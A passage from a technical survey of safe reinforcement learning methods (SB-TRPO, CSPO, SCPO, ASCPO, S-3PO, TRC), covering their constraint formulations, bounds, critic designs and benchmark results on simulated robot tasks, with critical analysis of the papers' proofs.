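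An ablation separates the effect of the new trust region from that of the longer recovery phase. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO without the lower recovery threshold had less regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region contributes to the improvement.

CPO also had lower regret than TRPO-Lagrangian on all four navigation tasks, for example 2,532 against 4,095 on Point Goal. This result favours CPO more than the cost rates from Safety Gym and GUARD did, perhaps partly because regret penalizes the swings of a Lagrange multiplier, which partly cancel out in an average.

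### SB-TRPO and the division of effort

Safety-Biased TRPO (SB-TRPO) is the method mentioned earlier for cost limits of zero. *SB-TRPO* assumes that training takes place in a simulator and requires only the final policy to be safe.

With a limit of zero, CPO spends nearly all its time in recovery, and the paper gives an example where this permanently blocks progress. Suppose a robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, it can take a safe action that earns a reward or an unsafe one that incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and acts safely. But as long as the unsafe action has nonzero probability, entering more often raises the expected cost, so exact recovery updates never increase the probability of entering. If the robot initially enters 10 per cent of the time, its return can never exceed a tenth of the best return.

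SB-TRPO demands less cost reduction per update. Let $J_C^*$ be the lowest cost return of any policy in the trust region. The idealized update maximizes return subject to

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-J_C^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)\le\delta.$$

The safety bias $\beta$, unrelated to C-TRPO's $\beta$, lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest cost reachable within the trust region is 16, a bias of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 17. The update can improve reward by choosing any policy in the trust region that meets this requirement. At $\beta=1$, the rule is the same as CPO's with a cost limit of zero, except in how it handles ties.

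For finite problems, the paper proves that the cost return converges to its minimum under the idealized update. If $\beta$ is below 1, the reward return also converges to the highest value that any minimum-cost policy can achieve. The theorem covers exact updates with true returns and gives no rate of convergence.

### Mixing two TRPO steps

The practical algorithm computes a TRPO step for reward, $x_r$, and a recovery step for cost, $x_c$, then takes a weighted average:

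$$x=(1-\mu)\,x_r+\mu\,x_c,\qquad \mu=\frac{b^Tx_r-\beta\,b^Tx_c}{b^Tx_r-b^Tx_c}.$$

This $\mu$ is the smallest weight on cost that achieves the required predicted reduction. It is zero if the reward step already achieves that reduction. The mixture is an average of two steps inside the KL ellipsoid, so it also stays inside this quadratic trust region.

The mixture can be much worse than the exact solution of the linearized problem. In the recovery example with $\beta=0.5$, the exact step is $(0.052,-0.193)$, which raises the predicted return. Mixing the steps $(0.2,0)$ and $(-0.141,-0.141)$ with $\mu=0.71$ gives $(-0.041,-0.100)$. This lowers the predicted cost by 0.141, as the exact step does, but it also lowers the predicted return and uses only 29 per cent of the allowed KL divergence.

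*SB-TRPO* uses the mixture on the grounds that the exact formula is numerically fragile. But the exact formula would need little extra computation, since both use the same two conjugate-gradient solutions.

By a second theorem, with exact gradients and a short enough step, the mixture lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is nonzero. It also doesn't lower the return if $\beta$ is below 1 and the pure cost step does not reduce the predicted return. The example above fails this last condition. In the paper's measurements on the Car Circle task, most of SB-TRPO's updates were 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient, so they raised the predicted return. Most of CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it.

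### SB-TRPO's trials

The trials used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at their hardest level. Each method trained for 20 million time steps with five seeds, and all the baselines had a cost limit of zero. SB-TRPO used a bias of 0.75 throughout.

| Task | SB-TRPO: return | SB-TRPO: cost | SB-TRPO: episodes without cost | CPO: return | CPO: cost | CPO: episodes without cost |
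|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Point Push | 0.43 | 8.0 | 79% | −1.6 | 5.8 | 77% |
| Car Push | 0.53 | 14 | 71% | −1.4 | 4.2 | 93% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% | 880 | 0 | 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 | 0.87 | 98% | −3.8 | 0.016 | 99% |

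SB-TRPO earned a positive return on all seven tasks, while CPO did so on only two. But SB-TRPO had a higher cost than CPO on six of the seven, and about a third of its Goal episodes contained a violation. That is a poor result for a method aimed at hard constraints, and the paper recommends adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

CPO's low costs are weak evidence of good performance, because a robot can avoid hazards by staying away from the goal. In an additional test with a cost limit of 15, which allows a fairer comparison, CPO completed 69 per cent of Point Goal episodes without cost, almost the same as SB-TRPO. C-TRPO completed 66 per cent safely. With unsafe episodes counted as zero, the average return was 0.29 for CPO, 1.2 for C-TRPO and 1.6 for SB-TRPO, but SB-TRPO's advantage over C-TRPO was small compared with the spread between runs.

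The zero-limit test provides little information about C-TRPO's trust region. A policy never has positive slack when the cost limit is zero, so C-TRPO's barrier has no feasible interior to act in. In this test, C-TRPO's returns on Point Goal and Car Goal were −2.5 and −2.1, even lower than CPO's.

Other differences favoured SB-TRPO. It used less damping than CPO and 50 conjugate-gradient corrections per solution, compared with CPO's 15. It also estimated advantages directly from recorded returns, without a critic, while CPO used GAE. On Swimmer, switching SB-TRPO to GAE with the same bias of 0.75 reduced its average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, from 48 to 0.67. Raising the bias to 0.8 with GAE brought the return on Swimmer up to only 18, although it gave results similar to the main version's on the three other tasks tested.

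### CSPO and sensitivity to the constraint

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, or CSPO, keeps the carried-over multiplier of the Lagrangian method and adds a correction for violations. *CSPO* derives the correction from the shortest parameter step that would remove the predicted excess $c$:

$$x=-\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

CPO's step to the cost boundary, $-(c/s)H^{-1}b$, becomes this step if the identity matrix replaces $H$. CSPO therefore measures distance by the change in parameters, whereas CPO measures it by the change in the policy's behaviour.

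Applying the whole correction at once would be risky with noisy gradients, so CSPO turns it into a penalty. Let $\hat c(\theta)$ be the excess that the surrogate predicts for parameters $\theta$. The update minimizes

$$-\hat L(\theta)+\nu\,\hat c(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,\max\big(0,\hat c(\theta)\big)^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{\|b\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat L$ is the reward surrogate and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes $w$ once at the start of each update. Differentiating the penalty shows that the cost gradient receives an effective multiplier of $\nu+\alpha w\max(0,\hat c)$.

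Sensitivity here means the length of the cost gradient. Suppose the excess is 10 and $\alpha=0.3$. If the gradient has length 1, the correction adds 3 to the multiplier. If it has length 5, a given parameter change affects cost five times as much, and the correction adds only 0.12. In plain gradient descent, both corrections would lower the predicted cost at the same rate. An ordinary quadratic penalty would lower it 25 times as fast in the second case as in the first, and could overshoot.

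The penalty is zero unless the predicted excess is positive, so it does not change the constrained optimum. CSPO also proves that a small enough gradient step reduces the violation, but only when the violation exceeds a threshold that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Below that threshold, the reward gradient can still increase the cost.

CSPO is a trust-region method only in a loose sense. It clips probability ratios as PPO does and takes several steps with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter. This rescaling means that $\alpha$ no longer equals the fraction of the excess that an update removes. After each step the program checks the average KL divergence and ends the update if it exceeds 0.02, without undoing the last step. The divergence therefore affects when the update stops but not its direction. The paper calls CSPO a first-order primal-dual method and suggests measuring sensitivity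 with the Fisher matrix in future work.

### CSPO's trials

The trials covered nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million time steps. The results are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters, over the last 100 rounds of training. On seven of the tasks they were:

| Task | CSPO: return | CSPO: cost | CPO: return | CPO: cost | C-TRPO: return | C-TRPO: cost |
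|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 | 24.5 | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,043 | 18.0 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 | 18.0 | 6,213 | 18.3 | 5,451 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 | 7.1 | 1,639 | 28.1 | 1,597 | 23.2 |
| Car Button | 0.70 | 23.4 | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.65 | 34.8 |
| Car Goal | 27.1 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 28.3 |
| Point Button | 10.2 | 24.4 | 7.0 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 28.9 |
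| Point Goal | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 24.8 |

CSPO met the cost limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO had a return of 2,749 compared with CSPO's 2,008, at almost the same cost. The CPO baseline came from OmniSafe, so the sign and unit errors described earlier may have affected it. Even so, its costs on Car Button and Point Goal were close to those in C-TRPO's trials.

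The paper attributes CSPO's advantage to its sensitivity weight $w$, arguing that CSPO would resemble an existing method, APPO, with $w=1$. But APPO also differs in other details, and it used one penalty setting for all tasks, while CSPO used $\alpha=0.85$ for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. Setting $w=1$ in CSPO itself would be a better test.

CSPO also took longer to recover from violations where the cost gradient was steep. On the Humanoid task, for example, recovery took 6.2 rounds of training in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. The paper presents this as useful caution, but the slower recovery could also mean that the weight reduces the correction too much.

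### Overshooting and estimation error

Changing the region or the step rule directly addresses updates that move too far towards the limit. It also gives some protection against noise in the measured cost. In the earlier example, a batch that understated the cost by 7 led CPO to exceed its limit by 7. C-TRPO's quadratic region would allow a predicted rise of less than 0.4 from a policy exactly at the limit, with costs counted as episode totals, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, so the next batch can reveal the mistake before it grows.

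A wrong cost gradient is harder to guard against, because C-TRPO narrows its trust region along the estimated gradient. In the earlier three-parameter example, the true cost gradient was $(1,1,0)$, the estimate was $(1,1,1)$ and the slack was 0.05. CPO's step raised the true cost by 0.114. C-TRPO's step is about $(0.164,-0.080,-0.080)$. Its predicted cost increase is 0.004, but the true increase is 0.084, so the policy still exceeds its limit. C-TRPO underestimates the increase by 0.080, compared with 0.064 for CPO.

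C-TRPO's results are consistent with this distinction. Its largest improvements came on tasks where the cost depends on the robot's own speed. It made little difference on three of the four navigation tasks, where contact with hazards is rarer and harder to predict. On the Ant task, regret rose with the amount of noise added to the cost critic's estimates.

Estimation error probably explains only part of the weak navigation results. Once a policy is over the limit, C-TRPO takes the same recovery step as CPO, so its barrier cannot help a robot whose cost stays at 35. Running both methods with much larger batches would show how much of the remaining violation comes from noise.

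SB-TRPO has no separate protection against bad estimates either. In the paper's measurements, the linear model accurately predicted the change in the cost surrogate, but the prediction and the check used the same samples. The paper attributes some of the remaining violations to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods it tested.

Noise in the estimated cost gradient weakens CSPO's correction. In the three-parameter example, the estimated squared length of the cost gradient is 3 instead of 2, which makes $w$ a third too small. CSPO smooths $w$ over time to limit such errors, and the paper lists the method's reliance on accurate cost gradients as a limitation.

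Unlike C-TRPO and SB-TRPO, CSPO has a carried-over multiplier that can correct a persistent prediction error. This multiplier may contribute more to CSPO's low navigation costs than the sensitivity weight does. In the same trials, PPO-Lagrangian, which has the multiplier but no sensitivity weight, ended the four navigation tasks with costs between 22.0 and 26.8, while CPO's ranged from 25.0 to 33.3.

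## Limits on the cost at every state

C-TRPO, SB-TRPO and CSPO change how a policy approaches its limit, but like CPO they limit an expected total of costs, which can hide a rare severe cost. Suppose the cost at each time step is the distance in centimetres that a robot arm reaches over the walkway, and the expected total per run may not exceed 10. Each of these behaviours meets that limit:

| Behaviour | Reach over the walkway | Expected total | Expected maximum | Runs that ever exceed 2 cm |
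|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1 cm for 10 steps in every run | 10 | 1 | None |
| Deep | 10 cm for one step in every run | 10 | 10 | All |
| Rare | 100 cm for 10 steps in one run out of 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

A state-wise limit $w$ applies to each step separately:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\quad\text{at every time step }t.$$

With $w=2$, the shallow behaviour always stays within the limit, the deep behaviour always exceeds it, and the rare behaviour exceeds it in one run out of 100.

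*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted CPO to limits of this kind. Its formal definition is weaker than the one above because it limits only the expected cost at each step. The rare behaviour would satisfy it, since its expected cost is at most 1 cm at any step. Even this weaker version needs one constraint per step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, CPO's dual would require 1,001 runs of the conjugate gradient method at every update. The paper's algorithm, SCPO, replaces these constraints with a single limit on the expected maximum cost.

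### Turning a maximum into a sum

CPO's theory applies to sums of costs, so SCPO rewrites the maximum as a sum. Let $M_t$ be the largest cost before step $t$. The increment $D_t$ is the amount by which the next cost exceeds it:

$$D_t=\max\big(C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-M_t,\;0\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t.$$

At the first step, the increment is the cost itself. Here is a run of five steps:

| Step | Cost | Increment | Largest cost so far |
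|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The increments add up to 5, the largest cost in the run.

An increment depends on the past as well as on the present state. A cost of 3 adds 3 to the maximum in a run that was free of cost until then, but nothing after a cost of 5. SCPO therefore includes $M_t$ in the state that the policy and the critics receive, which makes the problem a Markov decision process again. If an episode ends after step $H$, the constraint is

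$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}D_t\Big]\le w.$$

The sum has no discount factor, because discounted increments would not add up to the maximum. SCPO still discounts the reward.

If the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 in any run with a violation, so $J_D$ is the probability of at least one violation per run. This is often closer to what a designer wants than the expected number of violations. But once a robot has hit an obstacle, hitting it again leaves the maximum at 1, so the constraint doesn't discourage further violations. Since $M_t$ is part of the state, the policy could learn to stop avoiding obstacles after the first collision.

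SCPO limits the expected maximum, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. The rare behaviour has an expected maximum of 1 cm, which meets the limit of 2 cm, although the arm sometimes reaches a metre over the walkway. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy can still violate constraints when in use.

### The bound and its dependence on the horizon

The bound on the change in $J_D$ follows the same route as CPO's, with a finite sum over the steps of an episode in place of the infinite discounted one. Let $\bar D_{TV}$ be the total variation between the policies, averaged over the steps of an episode under the current policy, and let $\epsilon_D$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average increment advantage. Then

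$$J_D(\pi')\le J_D(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_D^\pi(\hat s_t,a)\big]\Big]+2(H+1)^2\,\epsilon_D\,\bar D_{TV},$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the state with $M_t$ included. Zhao and colleagues print only one factor of $H+1$, but their state frequencies add up to $H+1$ instead of 1, which supplies the other.

As in the earlier finite-horizon bounds, the number of steps replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the coefficients are nearly the same:

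| Horizon | CPO: $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ | SCPO: $2(H+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.99$, or 100 steps | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| $\gamma=0.999$, or 1,000 steps | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

These coefficients leave out one advantage of SCPO. The increments in a run add up to at most the largest possible cost of one step, so $\epsilon_D$ cannot exceed that cost. In CPO's bound, $\epsilon_C$ can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that cost, because one action can cause many later costs.

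The proof assumes that the process stops after $H+1$ steps, which requires the state to include the time step. SCPO's state includes the largest cost so far but not the time step.

### The trust-region update

SCPO maximizes the reward surrogate within a KL trust region, subject to

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}(\hat s_t,a)\big]\Big]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\tfrac{\delta}{2}}\;\le\;w.$$

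CPO leaves the error term out of its constraint, so an update can violate the limit by up to that amount in the worst case. SCPO keeps the term as a safety margin, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that an exact update therefore never raises the expected maximum cost above $w$.

The printed margin is too small to support this conclusion. If $\delta$ limits the average KL divergence per step, the bound above requires $(H+1)^2$ where the update has $H+1$. If $\delta$ limits the sum over the episode, which is the literal reading of the formulas, the margin is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$. The experiments used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.02$, which gives a printed margin of $200\,\epsilon_D$. The smaller correction raises it to about $6,300\,\epsilon_D$. Since the surrogate can fall by at most $1,000\,\epsilon_D$, a policy with any cost could then never satisfy a limit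 of zero.

The guarantee on reward has a similar error. The paper's second proposition limits the possible loss to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but the theorem it relies on has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, as in CPO.

In practice, SCPO linearizes the problem, solves it through CPO's dual, and uses the same kind of recovery step and line search. Zhao and colleagues compared the surrogate with the true expected maximum for a point robot among eight hazards. After the early stages of training, the surrogate stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. They take this as evidence that the bound is tight. However, a margin of $200\,\epsilon_D$ can be that small only if $\epsilon_D$ is at most about 0.000005, so the plotted surrogate probably included little of the worst-case margin.

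### A critic for rare increments

SCPO's cost critic predicts how much further the highest cost so far will rise before the episode ends. Along any run, the correct target falls in steps, reaching zero once the largest cost has occurred. If that happens at step 50 of 1,000, about 95 per cent of the targets are zero, so a network can achieve a small average error by predicting almost zero everywhere, including just before a collision.

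Zhao and colleagues discard zero-valued targets at random until they no longer outnumber the nonzero ones. For a drone among eight hazards, this raised reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the nonzero targets instead did not give promising results.

Discarding zeros also biases the critic's predictions upward. Suppose that in some state, the maximum rises by 1 in one run out of 20 and stays the same in the others. The correct prediction is 0.05, but a critic trained on equal numbers of zeros and ones learns to predict 0.5. This bias gives the policy a stronger signal of danger, much as the deliberate overestimates of earlier critics did. The bias may be useful, but part of SCPO's safety could come from it rather than from the limit on the maximum.

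### SCPO's trials

The trials used an extended version of Safety Gym in which a robot has to reach a goal. The cost of entering a hazard was the depth of the intrusion, and each step in contact with a pillar cost 1. Every safe method had a cost limit of zero. Training took 6 million time steps for the simpler robots and 30 million for the more complex ones, with two random seeds per method. The table shows final returns and total costs per episode on seven of the 14 tasks with tabulated results:

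| Task | TRPO: return | TRPO: cost | CPO: return | CPO: cost | SCPO: return | SCPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 2.58 | 0.541 | 2.64 | 0.294 | 2.58 | 0.143 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 2.60 | 0.428 | 2.57 | 0.552 | 2.54 | 0.006 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.61 | 3.481 | 2.64 | 0.566 | 2.42 | 0.259 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 2.63 | 0.484 | 2.63 | 0.420 | 2.56 | 0.153 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 2.42 | 0.456 | 2.42 | 0.694 | 2.38 | 0.048 |
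| Ant, 8 hazards | 2.62 | 0.187 | 2.61 | 0.133 | 2.59 | 0.033 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 2.65 | 0.327 | 2.62 | 0.178 | 2.58 | 0.055 |

SCPO's final cost was lower than CPO's on all 14 tasks, and about a third as large on average. Its cost rate over all of training was the lowest of the nine methods on every task. The other methods included TRPO-Lagrangian and two that correct each action with a learned model of the cost. One of those two, TRPO-SL, had a slightly lower final cost than SCPO on two drone tasks, but it was far worse than unconstrained TRPO on some ground-robot tasks.

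The small loss of return is weak evidence that SCPO reaches the goal efficiently, because a long detour earns about the same total as a direct path. At each step the robot earns the distance it has gained towards the goal, plus 1 on arrival, and then the episode ends. With a humanoid, SCPO took longer routes around the hazards. Its cost per time step was the lowest of all the methods, but its cost per episode was higher than that of several others.

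With a limit of zero and no negative costs, limiting the maximum cost allows exactly the same policies as limiting the discounted total, those that never incur a cost. Zhao and colleagues attribute SCPO's success to limiting the maximum, but its advantage must then come from how it learns, for example from its undiscounted costs, the extra state variable or the rebalanced critic. A test with a positive limit would show whether limiting the maximum prevents severe violations. Zhao and colleagues also plot the average maximum only for SCPO, so the trials do not compare the methods on the quantity that SCPO limits.

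### Adding the variance

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to extend the limit from the average run to nearly every run. Let $X$ be the largest cost in a run. Their method, ASCPO, adds a multiple of the variance to the constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]+k\,\mathrm{Var}(X)\le w.$$

The shallow behaviour has no variance and still meets a limit of 2 cm. The rare behaviour has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so it exceeds the limit for any $k$ above about 0.01.

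If the variance of every policy is at least some positive number $\psi$, the constraint implies

$$\Pr(X\le w)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1}.$$

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that $X$ exceeds its mean by $t$ or more by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+t^2)$. Setting $t=k\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$ gives the result. The result holds for any distribution of costs, and ASCPO needs no model of the robot's movements.

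The assumption that the variance has a positive lower bound $\psi$ is awkward, because the guarantee weakens as $\psi$ shrinks. A factor of $k\approx44$ guarantees a probability of at least 95 per cent when $\psi=0.01$, but only 16 per cent when $\psi=0.0001$. A policy that never incurs a cost has zero variance, so if the search includes one, $\psi$ is zero and so is the guaranteed probability. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this problem, because Cantelli's inequality then gives a probability of at least $1-1/(k^2+1)$ whatever the variance.

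ASCPO also has to bound the variance of a policy that has not yet run. It splits the variance into two parts, the variance within each starting state, averaged over starting states, and the variance of the means across starting states. For example, a robot arm might start near the walkway half the time, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and far away the other half, with a mean of 1 and no variance. The average variance is then 2 and the variance of the means is 1, for a total of 3. ASCPO bounds each part with a surrogate based on the old policy's data plus an allowance for error.

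The published allowance contains a mistake. For finite horizons without discounting, it includes the factor $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is a number of steps. This factor is negative when $h$ exceeds 1, so the allowance falls as the policies move apart. Zhao and colleagues obtain this factor by letting $\gamma$ approach 1 in an expression proportional to $(\gamma-\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which has no finite limit. For $h=2$, this fraction is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. A direct finite-horizon argument could probably repair the proof, but the allowance would be large.

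The ASCPO algorithm, as implemented, does not follow the theorem closely. It replaces one error term, and a constant that should equal 1, with adjustable settings, and it takes an average over states where the theory requires a maximum. The paper reports that these changes made training more stable and that ASCPO greatly outperformed existing methods in simulated locomotion tasks. Those results can support the variance term as a useful penalty, but they do not establish the stated probability.

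### A safety monitor and imagined costs

SCPO and ASCPO still learn which states are dangerous by entering them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed S-3PO in *Learn With Imagination*, which places a safety monitor between the policy and the robot during training. The monitor uses a safety index $\phi$ that is positive in dangerous states and depends on the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach. Before each step, a model of the robot predicts the next state. If the index would be too high in that state, the monitor replaces the proposed action $a$ with the nearest acceptable action, $a^*$.

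A policy that the monitor always protects may never learn to be safe by itself. S-3PO therefore charges it an imaginary cost:

$$\Delta\phi=\phi(\text{next state after }a)-\phi(\text{next state after }a^*).$$

Suppose for simplicity that the index is the shortfall from a required distance of 50 cm. If the proposed action would bring the robot to 20 cm from an obstacle and the monitor keeps it at 50 cm, the imaginary cost is 30, although the robot was never in danger. S-3PO applies SCPO's construction to these costs, with a limit of zero on the expected maximum. After training, the policy runs without the monitor.

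This approach needs far more outside knowledge than CPO or SCPO:

- A designer must specify which states are safe.
- Training requires an exact model of the robot, such as a simulator, that can predict the result of any action. The robot's movements must not be random.
- The monitor's guarantee applies to mobile robots avoiding obstacles on a plane, which must be able to produce every combination of acceleration and turning speed within known bounds.
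- The time step must be very short, and at most one obstacle may be critical at any moment.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a run has no imaginary cost during training, the run without the monitor is identical and therefore free of violations. The result no longer applies if the monitor would have intervened even once, because the unprotected robot then continues into states that never occurred in training. A low expected imaginary cost therefore does not guarantee a low real cost, and Sun and colleagues leave the relationship between the two to future work.

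### S-3PO's trials

The nine tasks came from GUARD, again with two seeds and a limit of zero. One baseline, TRPO-ISSA, used the same monitor in training but no imaginary cost. The table shows costs per episode at the end of training. Only the column for S-3PO with its monitor includes the monitor's protection.

| Task | SCPO | TRPO-ISSA, monitor off | S-3PO, monitor on | S-3PO, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
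| Point, 1 hazard | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.171 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.267 | 0.344 |

S-3PO usually learned to act without needing its monitor to intervene. With eight hazards, the monitor intervened in about 3 per cent of the point robot's steps, compared with 34 per cent under TRPO-ISSA. But with the monitor off, the same policy had a higher cost than SCPO's.

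The walker results contradict the claim of zero violations during training. The walker's cost was 0.267 with the monitor on, almost twice SCPO's final cost without the monitor, and the monitor intervened as often as it did under TRPO-ISSA. The monitor's guarantee requires a robot that can produce every acceleration and turn on demand, which a two-legged robot probably cannot do. Sun and colleagues also report a cost rate of 0.0002 for both the ant and the task with eight pillars. If that rate covers all 6 million training steps, it amounts to roughly 1,200 units of cost. However, they report identical rates for training and evaluation, so one set may be an error.

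Safety also reduced the return. S-3PO's return without the monitor was 2.03 with eight pillars and 2.20 for the ant, compared with 2.42 and 2.63 for SCPO. Since detours barely affect the return in these tasks, the robots probably failed to reach some of their goals.

Unlike SCPO, S-3PO trains its critic with a larger penalty on any prediction above the previous step's target, because the targets never rise during a run. This penalty pushes predictions down, whereas SCPO's removal of zeros pushes them up. In the earlier example with a correct value of 0.05, doubling the weight of overestimates would lower the prediction to about 0.026. In a test with four hazards, heavier penalties gave lower cost rates. Both changes appear to help, so it remains unclear which kind of critic error does the most harm.

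### Limits on the cost still to come

Some newer work limits severe costs without tracking a maximum. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an extreme quantile to CPO's constraint on total cost. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected cost still to come at every point of a run. For every history $h$ that the policy can reach, ending in state $s_t$, it requires

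$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{t'-t}\,c(s_{t'},a_{t'})\,\Big|\,h\Big]\le\theta(s_t),$$

where $\theta(s_t)$ is a threshold for that state. The definition covers problems with finitely many states and actions.

A limit on the expected remaining cost at every state can exclude the rare behaviour that SCPO's limit allows. Suppose the arm reaches a metre over the walkway only after it drops a part. Before the drop, the expected total cost is 10. Just after it, the expected cost of the remaining steps is close to 1,000, far above a threshold of 10, so the policy must respond safely to a dropped part, however rarely that happens. The limit can still allow a severe cost that comes without warning and lasts a single step. If the arm has a 1 per cent chance of reaching out by 100 cm for one step, the expected cost beforehand is only 1, and afterwards that step no longer counts towards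 the remaining cost.

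## Limits on tail risk and on the worst case

A severe cost that comes without warning shows up only in how costs vary from run to run. Suppose a designer records the total cost of ten runs under each of two robot-arm policies:

| Policy | Cost of each run, in increasing order | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 |
| Erratic | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 20, 50 | 10 |

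A limit on expected cost treats the two policies alike, but two measures from finance tell them apart. Let $Z$ be the total cost of a run. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the lowest threshold that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{\eta:\Pr(Z>\eta)\le\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, two of the ten runs may exceed the threshold, so the value at risk is 12 for the steady arm and 9 for the erratic one. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The steady arm's two worst runs have costs of 13 and 14, so its CVaR is 13.5. For the erratic arm, those costs are 20 and 50, so the CVaR is 35.

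By value at risk, the erratic arm looks safer, because this measure ignores how far the worst runs go beyond the threshold. CVaR takes that distance into account. The formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\eta\Big(\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,Z-\eta)\big]\Big)$$

also works when $\alpha$ does not correspond to a whole number of runs. For the erratic arm, $\eta=9$ gives $9+5\times(11+41)/10=35$. CVaR is never below the value at risk, so a policy whose CVaR is at most $d$ exceeds $d$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its runs.

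### TRC and the normal approximation

A trust-region update has to predict a candidate's CVaR from the current policy's data. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, made this possible by assuming that the discounted cost of a run follows a normal distribution. Only its mean $J_C$ and mean square $J_S=\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ then matter:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\approx J_C+k_\alpha\sqrt{J_S-J_C^2},\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

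where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $k_\alpha$ is 0 at $\alpha=1$, 1.40 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 1.65 at $\alpha=0.125$, the level in TRC's experiments.

For the steady arm at $\alpha=0.2$, the formula gives 13.4, close to the true 13.5. For the erratic arm it gives 30.1 instead of 35, and at $\alpha=0.1$ it gives 35.3 instead of 50. The approximation is therefore least accurate for policies with rare, severe costs, the policies that a limit on CVaR should exclude.

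The mean square has a recursion like that of an ordinary value function. If the first step costs $C$ and the rest of the run costs $Z'$, then $Z=C+\gamma Z'$ and

$$Z^2=C^2+2\gamma CZ'+\gamma^2Z'^2.$$

TRC trains another critic to predict this square from each state. The critic supplies an advantage $A_S^\pi$, which measures how much an action raises the expected square. The surrogate for the mean square is

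$$L^S_\pi(\pi')=J_S(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_S^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_2^\pi$ is the state distribution with $\gamma^2$ in place of $\gamma$. Let $D$ be the largest total variation between the policies in any state, and $\sigma(\pi')$ the standard deviation of the new policy's cost. Kim and Oh's upper bound is

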